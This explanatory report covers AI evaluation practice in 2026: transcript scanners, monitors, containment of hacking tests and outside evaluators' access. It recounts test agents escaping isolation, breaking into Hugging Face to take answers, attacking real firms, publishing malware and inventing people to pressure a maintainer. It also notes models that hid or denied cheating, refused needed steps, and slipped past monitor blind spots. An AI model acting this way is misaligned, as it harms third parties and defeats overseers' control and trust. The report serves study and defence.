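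In their worked example, a model did unexpectedly badly on Cybench over ten runs of 40 puzzles. The researchers read some of the low-scoring transcripts and found that the model had declined important steps, often calling them too dangerous. They searched for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", but this missed refusals phrased differently, so they gave a language model detailed instructions for sorting transcripts into four groups, from no refusal to persistent refusal. Without this analysis, the low score would have looked like a lack of skill.

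Reading a sample by hand isn't enough. CAISI warns that spot checks may miss rare cheating. If a model cheats successfully in 0.3% of runs, someone who reads 100 random transcripts has only about a 26% chance of seeing a case. But scanners also make mistakes. Dubois and colleagues report that scanners sometimes start doing the task instead of grading it, or describe something that isn't in the transcript. They recommend making the scanner cite the relevant passage and having human graders check transcripts it didn't flag, ideally without knowing its verdicts.

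For *HACKTRACE* (2026), a study of shortcuts in programming tasks, a person outside the research team labelled 305 transcripts without seeing the AI judge's labels. The person agreed with the study's final labels 97.0% of the time on whether the model had taken a shortcut, but only 78.5% of the time on which type of shortcut it was. A scanner this accurate could be good enough to exclude successes that relied on shortcuts from a score, but less reliable for explaining what went wrong. The person used a language model to help read the code, so the check wasn't entirely free of AI.

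Cheating is harder to detect in long transcripts. *Aligning Autoresearch* introduces a collection of 169 transcripts that contain cheating, with a median length of more than a million characters. The median transcript has 264 commands, and only one is a cheat. A scanner that wrongly flagged 1% of the honest commands would raise two or three false alarms for every real case. The researchers inserted the cheating in 128 of the transcripts because agents didn't produce enough varied examples naturally. A scanner's results on the collection may therefore not show how well it detects cheating that agents do on their own.

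Scanners also work best on behaviour that somebody has already described. OpenAI's monitor caught 97.6% of serious misbehaviour in a set of just 21 real transcripts. The company then removed descriptions of particular kinds of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions, to simulate new kinds. The monitor still rated 95% of the serious cases at level 2 or higher on its severity scale, but fewer than half at level 3, where human review mainly starts. OpenAI says it is developing further checks for unusual cases at the lower levels.

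Kirgis and colleagues discuss the objections that using AI to judge AI only moves the problem and that it costs money evaluators could spend on more tests. They reply that looking for a specific behaviour in a transcript is much easier than completing a long task, and that evaluators often learn more from reading a few transcripts closely than from extra runs. Their own work on a customer-service benchmark for airline agents supports the second point. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks, and when they removed those, the average share of tasks that models solved five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Running the faulty tasks more times would have made the original figure more precise but would not have corrected it.

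### What the reasoning reveals

A transcript is more useful if it includes the model's reasoning. OpenAI found that monitors were substantially better at detecting certain properties of a model's behaviour when they had access to its reasoning than when they had only its actions. Apollo couldn't have reported the 52% figure without access to the reasoning. METR supports OpenAI's policy of not training models on the content of their reasoning, because penalising suspicious thoughts might teach a model to hide them.

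However, UK AISI found that models often didn't mention cheating in their reasoning when they cheated. Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the step where it cheated, because it controls how much it writes at each step. Other models considered in their reasoning whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. UK AISI didn't have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5, so it left them out of this part of the analysis.

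Asking the models afterwards was no better. They didn't consistently admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules and answered honestly, but their answers would still be no more useful for detecting cheating.

### Making tests more like real work

If models behave differently in tests, evaluators can try to make the tests harder to recognise. Some clues are easy to remove. Dubois and colleagues mention a benchmark whose error messages showed the model a folder called "benchmark". The AI Security Institute worked on more realistic scenarios when it tested whether Claude Opus 4.5 and two earlier models would sabotage safety research.

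OpenAI took real coding sessions by its own staff, stopped them partway, and had GPT-5.5 continue. A simulator supplied the responses of outside tools so that the model couldn't affect real systems. To check the simulator, OpenAI asked GPT-5.4 Thinking to tell the real sessions from the simulated ones, and it picked the real one 52.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 Thinking in several categories. Both models showed serious misbehaviour (level 3) at a rate of 0.01%, and neither reached the highest level.

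This is better evidence about everyday behaviour than an invented scenario. GPT-5.5 may still have noticed something that GPT-5.4 Thinking missed when it compared the sessions. The method also can't replace Apollo's test, because employees' coding sessions rarely give a model a reason to fail on purpose. Evaluators have to invent situations that do, and the more unusual a situation is, the more likely the model is to recognise it as a test.

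## How can dangerous capabilities be tested without causing harm?

Making a test more realistic can make it more dangerous. Real attackers have internet access, hacking tools and perhaps a way around the model's safeguards, so evaluators who want to know what attackers could achieve often give the model the same advantages. These advantages make an accident both more likely and more serious.

Biology evaluators can partly avoid this problem by using harmless substitutes, such as the bacteria-infecting viruses in Anthropic's exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2. But an agent in a hacking test acts directly on computers, and if one of them belongs to someone outside the test, the test becomes a real attack. Between 21 July and early August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and UK AISI all disclosed such cases.

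### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI (2026) describes an internal test of hacking skill on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that it never meant to release. The models refused less than usual and ran without the filters used in OpenAI's products, because the company wanted to measure the most they could do. The test environment gave them no direct internet access, but they got out through a previously unknown weakness. They then reward hacked the test by breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, and taking the answers.

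The security teams at OpenAI and Hugging Face noticed the activity separately, and Hugging Face had stopped it on its own systems before the two companies made contact. Simon Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that Hugging Face already had. The models had also got into four accounts on four other services, and a week after its first disclosure OpenAI said it was still notifying service owners.

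Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks before the breach. The company traced the agents' behaviour back to May and, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, called the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security. If that is right, stronger barriers are not enough, because they don't make a model less likely to try to break through them.

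Outsiders examined only part of this history. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe working at OpenAI for a total of six days. The public relies mainly on OpenAI's own account of the missed warnings of May and June.

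### Anthropic and Irregular

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The security company Irregular had supplied the test environments. Anthropic had told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

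One model attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and accessed several hundred rows of the company's data. Another uploaded malicious software to a public registry. The software was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. A third model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

The earliest of these incidents took place in April, but nobody noticed until Anthropic began its review on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, identified the three incidents the next day, and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. When it published its report three days later, it still hadn't managed to reach one of the organisations, and the other two hadn't detected anything. An organisation breached in April could therefore have gone about three months without knowing.

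Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At that rate, an evaluator who did 1,000 runs would have a 4% chance of seeing at least one such incident, so a clean record from a small evaluator is weak evidence that its set-up is safe. The risk is also uneven, since four of the six runs used the same scenario.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models believed they were in a simulation. This explanation is fairly convincing for the internal research model, which stopped when it realised that its target was real. It is less convincing for Claude Opus 4.7, which recognised in all four runs that the company was real and carried on. Anthropic says the model assumed that the real company was part of the exercise, but in its description of the incident it reports this reasoning for only two of the four runs.

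Other developers had similar problems. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* describes a separate test of an OpenAI model with Irregular, in which a supposedly isolated environment could reach the internet and the model attacked a real site with the same name as the fictional target. Irregular said its customers' disclosures all came from the same underlying issue in one test scenario. A contractor's mistake can therefore affect several developers at once, even if each has checked its own systems.

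Meta acknowledged in August that an independent testing company had told it that one of its models had breached the constraints of a test, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses some work on new AI model over cybersecurity concerns*. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses work on new Astra model to boost safeguards* adds that the recently released model had got into a third party's computer system. Mint also reports that the research firm Frontier Security saw Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 get out of its test environment and onto the internet.

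### UK AISI's 122 runs

UK AISI deliberately left internet access open so that agents could download tools, whereas OpenAI's models broke through a barrier and Anthropic wrongly believed that one was in place. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve one of two practice networks with the developers' hacking filters switched off. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent invented several people and used them to press the maintainer of a public software project to approve malicious code. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

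The agents began these actions on 25 July. The institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July and stopped the runs within an hour. The alert came from general security monitoring, since the institute had no monitoring for the evaluation itself. The institute told GitHub, which hosts the project, before publishing its report in August, and worked with GitHub to notify the users the agents had contacted. The report gives no dates for either step.

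| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

These shares are less reliable than they look. The Wilson interval for Mythos 5 would run from 11% to 35%, but the formula assumes the runs are independent, and these weren't. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used its accounts. Evaluators therefore need to isolate test runs from each other as well as from the outside world.

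The test's design was partly to blame. In several runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules. Nobody had told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to use the internet only for downloads. However, some agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended, so the faulty instructions can't be the whole explanation.

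### What each organisation stopped and changed

All three organisations paused some of their work:

| Organisation | What it paused | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All cyber evaluations, from 23 July | More monitoring of test transcripts, better tools for investigating them, closer checks on contractors |
| OpenAI | Research in which models could run code or reach the internet, two weeks of some training, and part of its work on the Astra model | Stronger isolation, fewer standing permissions, wider monitoring |
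| UK AISI | Its highest-risk cyber evaluations, for about nine weeks | Tighter internet controls, live monitoring, checks that tasks are solvable as intended |

OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, says that Anthropic also temporarily halted some training. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) gives the most detailed account of OpenAI's measures. UK AISI worked with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on its changes. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says the institute was ready to resume most evaluations around 1 October.

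OpenAI's plans for outside testers were less definite. On 7 August, it said it would give them recommendations for evaluating its more advanced models safely. A recommendation is weaker than a condition of access, because a tester can ignore it and still receive the model.

OpenAI has since tested its new monitoring on a simulation of the July incident. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the system could have raised an alert about 30 minutes after the first escape, more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI built the system knowing what had happened.

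A real incident in September is better evidence. A model found a way onto the internet from an environment that was meant to be isolated. The monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at it three minutes later. But containment had failed again, even though OpenAI had spent weeks strengthening it. The company paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days.

### Which controls would help?

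The organisations' reports recommend broadly similar controls. Before a test, evaluators should decide what access it requires. UK AISI now expects its staff to justify internet access each time, and is building controls that allow some connections and block others. If an agent only needs certain tools, evaluators could install them beforehand.

Someone also has to check that the barriers work. Anthropic says that carefully validating every route to the internet would have helped prevent its incidents. Evaluators can use AI for some of this checking. In 2026, the AI Security Institute published a benchmark that measures whether agents can break out of test environments, and used advanced models to look for misconfigurations in its own research platform. Both efforts came before the institute's July incident but didn't prevent it, because the agents used access the institute had given them.

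Clear instructions take little effort and probably help. Anthropic thinks that Claude would probably not have gone onto the internet if its prompt had explained which systems were in scope. But UK AISI later gave GPT-6 Astra a list of the systems in scope in a simulation, and the model still occasionally attacked targets that weren't on it. Evaluators shouldn't rely on instructions to keep a model within scope.

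Monitoring during a test has to be fast enough to limit harm. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. Its staff then have another 30 minutes to show that the alert is a false alarm, and if they can't, they should pause the activity. A harmful action could therefore continue for about an hour, which is how long Claude's malicious software was available before the registry's own security systems removed it.

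Monitoring can also reduce the conflict between keeping a test safe and measuring what the agent can do. A monitor that steps in only when the agent leaves the permitted systems would let a hacking test proceed, whereas a filter that blocks all hacking would ruin it. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour in its three incidents. OpenAI concluded in its technical report that the guardrails in its products would have flagged the Hugging Face incident as unsafe. Evaluators could try adapting such safeguards to watch where an agent acts, while leaving it free to attack the practice network.

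### What containment costs

The safest approach is to simulate everything, including the internet. UK AISI did this when it tested GPT-6 Astra before release, again with the hacking filters off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the model carried out a complete attack on simulated software projects outside the scope of the test in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra often asked for permission first. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval.

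The test revealed a serious tendency without endangering anyone, but it can't be used to estimate how often Astra would do the same on the real internet. UK AISI says the main limitation is that the model may have noticed signs that it was in a simulation. The institute based the test on a failure it had already seen, and says finding new kinds of failure remains an urgent open problem.

The same uncertainty affects comparisons between models. UK AISI and Anthropic both investigated the institute's July incident and found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested. But XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organizations disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because the models were more aware of being tested.

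Evaluators have been trying to build tests that models can't distinguish from reality, but this creates a danger that a model may mistake the real world for a test. Mythos 5 initially reasoned that publishing its malicious software on the real internet would be unacceptable, then convinced itself that the real internet was simulated. Anthropic had told it that everything was a simulation, so a more truthful prompt might have been safer. But a model that knows its targets could be real may hold back, and evaluators would learn less about its skill.

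Containment also takes money and time. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers, and says that the tighter security has significantly delayed its research. Small outside evaluators may find the expense and delays harder to bear. Outside testers already had little time before a release, and Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that they often shared a single connection with a usage cap. Setting up stricter controls in the same few days would leave even less time for testing. Embedded evaluators could avoid this by using the developer's own secure environment, but they would then depend on the developer for more of their work.

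There is little evidence so far that developers are withholding models because of concerns about containment. Anthropic didn't give UK AISI early access to Claude Mythos 5.1, and the institute reportedly didn't get early access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI later in September either. But ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites a Politico report that the White House had asked the two companies to let American authorities test the later models first.

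### Who is responsible for a shared test?

In a shared test, the developer knows the model best, the contractor knows the environment, and whoever runs the test is usually best able to stop it. Each may assume that another has checked the parts it can't see. Anthropic says that it and Irregular could both have done more to prevent the incidents, but that it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. That is a sensible way for Anthropic to improve its own procedures, but it doesn't settle who must notify a victim or pay for the damage.

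The SC Media column proposes that contracts deal with some of this in advance. Contractors would keep a dated record of each run, including the version of the environment, its network access and which safeguards were on. If they later found a serious fault, even in another customer's test, they would have to tell every customer whose tests had used the faulty set-up. Customers could also ask which of their past runs were affected. These duties would have helped in Irregular's case, where one fault affected several customers.

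METR wants independent investigators to examine what went wrong in an incident, according to The Decoder. They would establish the conditions in which it happened, whether particular training caused the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests narrower ones to establish basic facts sooner. Anthropic and UK AISI have both said they plan to have METR review their incidents.

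The dates of those two incidents suggest another duty, to warn everyone else testing the same model. By 24 July, Anthropic knew that Mythos 5 had attacked real systems during a test. The unsanctioned actions at UK AISI, nearly all of them by Mythos 5, began the next day. In its report of the findings, published on 30 July, Anthropic doesn't say whether it had warned other testers before then.

An earlier warning might have led UK AISI to cut off internet access in time, but this is far from certain. OpenAI had described the Hugging Face attack publicly on 21 July, and the institute still allowed internet access after that. It admits that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

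## What may outside evaluators see and publish, and how independent are they?

Outside evaluators usually know much less about a model than its developer does, and their contracts may stop them from publishing some of what they learn. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised evaluators access similar to an employee's. The value of each promise depends on practical details, such as whom the evaluators may talk to and who can delete parts of their report.

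### Three levels of access

The European Union's code of practice calls for developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means in practice. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) try to make the term more precise by separating what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have for the evaluation.

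Evaluators with black-box access send the model questions and see its answers, and sometimes its reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words. White-box access lets evaluators examine everything inside the network and train the model further. Charnock and colleagues define three access levels by combining these types of access with different amounts of information.

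| Level | What evaluators get | Claims this can reasonably support | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access and minimal information | The model can do this task, or this attack gets past its safeguards | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box access and substantial information | The same claims with more precision, and some claims that an ability is missing | A release with a large jump in capability |
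| AL3 | White-box access and comprehensive information | The best-supported claims that a dangerous ability is missing | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

A successful attempt to elicit dangerous behavior is convincing at any level of access, so deeper access mainly helps evaluators interpret failed attempts. Suppose a model picks the dangerous option in a multiple-choice question once in every 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who asks the question 100 times has about a 10% chance of seeing that answer, and would need to ask about 3,000 times for a 95% chance. With grey-box access, the evaluator could directly read the model's probability for each option, including the 0.1%. This works less well for long answers, because a model can express the same dangerous idea in many ways.

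White-box access also lets evaluators train a model to stop refusing and then test its knowledge. But they can often get the same benefit more simply by using a version of the model without refusals, which Charnock and colleagues count as black-box access.

Evaluators who have no access to a model before release have to test the public product. Its safeguards can hide what the model can do, and its usage limits may prevent evaluators from running enough attempts for a reliable result. If they find something dangerous, the public already has access to the model.

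### From the model to the company

Evaluators with complete access to a finished model still can't see what happened during its development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack arose long before any release, so tests of a final version couldn't have caught it. A misaligned model could also do damage while only the developer's staff use it, for example by tampering with its successor. Whether anyone would notice depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which evaluators can't examine by questioning the model.

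Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want outsiders to audit the whole company, including its information security, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

At AAL-1, which Brundage and colleagues consider the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly draw conclusions about one system, such as that a filter blocked the attacks they tried. At AAL-2, auditors see more confidential evidence, take less on trust and look at risks across the company. They could then draw broader conclusions, such as that the company monitors its internal agents as its policy requires. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for advanced AI in general, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for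 the leading developers.

AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible, either technically or organisationally. Auditors would need to reach AAL-4 to rule out that the company had deceived them about something important, so for now every audit depends to some extent on the company's honesty.

Audit findings can also go out of date within days. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state its assumptions and expire automatically when they no longer hold. OpenAI changed GPT-5.5's safeguards several times after UK AISI broke them, so under this rule a finding about the original safeguards would have expired at the first important change.

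### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

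METR is in the highest of three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions. METR has similar publication rights and far more access. It can't reveal what Anthropic removes, but it can say publicly that it disagrees with the removal.

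SecureBio, which is in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Outsiders have asked for this kind of check. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticized Anthropic for relying largely on subjective evidence in its assessment of that model and for not disclosing any independent review of the confidential data. At a minimum, the reviewers wanted a third party to see all the evidence, ask follow-up questions and publish its conclusions. If Anthropic cooperates, SecureBio can see all the evidence and ask follow-up questions, but Anthropic could still refuse to let it publish. The company says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights after the current review.

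### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that evaluators would get some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems. What each evaluator can see depends on the particular subject it evaluates.

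| Evaluator | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people with employee-like access | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological risks | Material for a narrow review | Needs approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models undermine efforts to align or control them | Six people for four months, with agreed models and approved contacts | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information |
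| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Findings, with redactions of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks on site with a handful of models and selected tests | A report with redactions and no results for internal-only models |
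| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to models and systems | Some findings, but mainly advice to OpenAI's researchers |

(Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for good results.)

Apollo will examine four claims: that training doesn't reward subversion, that strong tests don't elicit it, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, threaten security or expose intellectual property. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable.

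Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work was an essential part of its deal with OpenAI. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes a rule that Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The right to explain limits is particularly useful here because Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something, so readers will at least know that information is missing.

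Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in the most detail. From early December, Transluce's staff will be able to read the models' reasoning, many old test transcripts, and documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. They can ask for more, but OpenAI can refuse. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, part of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted findings.

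The ban on publishing results for internal-only models is a serious limitation. Transluce will have access to at least one such model, and Apollo thinks some of the most severe risks may arise from internal use. If Transluce found that an unreleased model deceived its users, the committee would know, but the public and other developers wouldn't.

### Is this employee-like access?

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access", but the agreements don't provide it. Transluce says its access isn't comparable, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment is narrower than METR had proposed.

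The critics' main complaint is that evaluators have too little access to employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved, and it has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches the team. Von Arx also said that none of the evaluators could read the company's internal Slack messages, where staff may discuss problems that never reach a formal document.

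Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a company can't have the final say over much of an investigation and still call it independent. The magazine has a conflict of interest, since its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but its account of the terms largely matches what the evaluators have published. Mowshowitz is more positive about the choice of evaluators and glad the work is happening. However, he objects that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he regards as an embedded evaluator's primary job.

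OpenAI had also recently fired three safety researchers who, according to Mowshowitz, had been closely involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He writes that the company ostensibly fired them for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. One of them, Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the investigators, says the company now wants to quietly walk back Altman's promise. Another, Mikita Balesni, says outside auditors were still negotiating for small improvements in access the week he left.

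The three have a dispute with their former employer, so readers should treat their view of its motives with caution. But they saw the earlier collaboration from the inside. Even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, other employees may now be more nervous about talking to outsiders.

OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. It says evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and can request official statements about what they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, says the evaluators are getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

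These arrangements are probably adequate for technical questions, such as how a monitor works or why a training run stopped. They are much less suitable for finding out whether managers ignored a warning, because evaluators would have to tell OpenAI whom they wanted to ask. In October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would solve this problem without giving evaluators access to Slack.

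### Who controls the report

METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its June report on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI allowed the unflattering findings about cheating, but readers had no way to know whether it had insisted on other changes.

METR's work with Anthropic in September had a similar weakness. METR (2026) had API access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days, under an unpaid agreement. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final version. METR disclosed all this and warned that it hadn't tried to verify whether the model complied with Anthropic's policies or to judge how well aligned it was.

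The best evidence so far of how redaction works comes from two reports that METR published on 5 November. One of them, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, with access to training data, computing figures, results from unreleased models and interviews with staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

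Anthropic let METR share its overall conclusions freely but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose this and publish a table of which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but it acknowledged that the public still has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Much of the hidden evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently.

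Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he said that revealing exactly what drives the acceleration would show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR is worried about.

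This is a good reason to keep a training technique secret. But the argument could cover almost any valuable information about AI research, and Anthropic, which applies it, also benefits commercially from doing so. A regulator or another trusted outsider with access to the full report might be able to judge whether each redaction was necessary. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement, in which most readers see a public version while boards and, in some cases, regulators see the complete one.

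METR was able to disagree with Anthropic in public. In the second report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. McCandlish says METR's work on acceleration began well before the embedded programme and is separate from it. The redactions in that programme may therefore turn out to be narrower.

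How much a developer removes also depends on the subject. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from misaligned agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. Even so, it says the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report. Evidence that an agent misbehaves may embarrass a company, but it is less likely to help a competitor build a better model.

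### Why developers hold information back

Charnock and colleagues describe several risks of deeper access. Someone who can see a model's word probabilities may be able to work out its size and parts of its design. Someone who can study its safety filters learns how to get past them, and could leak that knowledge or use it. An evaluator who works with several developers could also unintentionally carry one company's methods to another. This is a realistic possibility, since METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

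Excluding customer data protects the privacy of people who never agreed to an outside review, but it probably also prevents METR from checking directly how Claude behaves with them. Deeper access also takes up employees' time, because they have to set up accounts, answer questions and supervise the evaluators.

Other industries handle these problems in fairly ordinary ways. Companies can give auditors temporary accounts that expire, record which files they open, or have them read the most sensitive documents in a supervised room. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing some material only to part of the auditing team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. None of this requires new technology, so secrecy alone isn't a good reason to refuse all deeper access.

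Evaluators have secrets too, such as their private test questions. Researchers have proposed technical ways to protect both sides:

- **Structured access:** Evaluators send requests through a controlled interface. They can run certain analyses of the model's internals, but never get a copy of the model.
- **Secure enclaves:** The developer supplies the model and the evaluator supplies the questions to an isolated part of a computer. Only the agreed result comes out, such as the score.
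- **Zero-knowledge proofs:** The developer uses cryptography to prove a statement about the model without revealing the data behind it. For example, it could prove that a published score came from a particular model.
- **AI-written summaries:** An AI system reads material that is too sensitive to share and reports only what the evaluators need to know.

Charnock and colleagues say that the privacy tools must become more efficient before companies can use them reliably at scale. Secure enclaves, for instance, still require everyone involved to be online at the same time. AI-written summaries have a more basic problem with accuracy. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, wrote that the analyses his team got from AI agents were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

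These methods would also do little about METR's redacted evidence. They can let an evaluator test a model without seeing its secrets, or let the public verify a calculation. But METR had already seen the evidence, and interpreting it required judgement that a cryptographic proof can't check.

### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

Both companies choose their own evaluators, a practice that outside experts have criticised. OpenAI also approves the Transluce employees who will work on site. It says it can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which are legitimate concerns. But it could also use this power to keep out a well-qualified critic, and outsiders might never find out.

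Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. But operational dependence is hard for an embedded team to avoid, because the team works in the developer's offices and on the developer's computers.

Transluce and its staff aren't taking payment from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI is covering the computing costs. METR wasn't paid for its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 either. The lack of payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but a developer can still put pressure on evaluators by controlling access to its models, because an organisation that can't test the leading models will struggle to publish anything important.

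Goodfire's relationship with OpenAI is less clear-cut. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, because Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Such work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but the public shouldn't treat it as an independent check.

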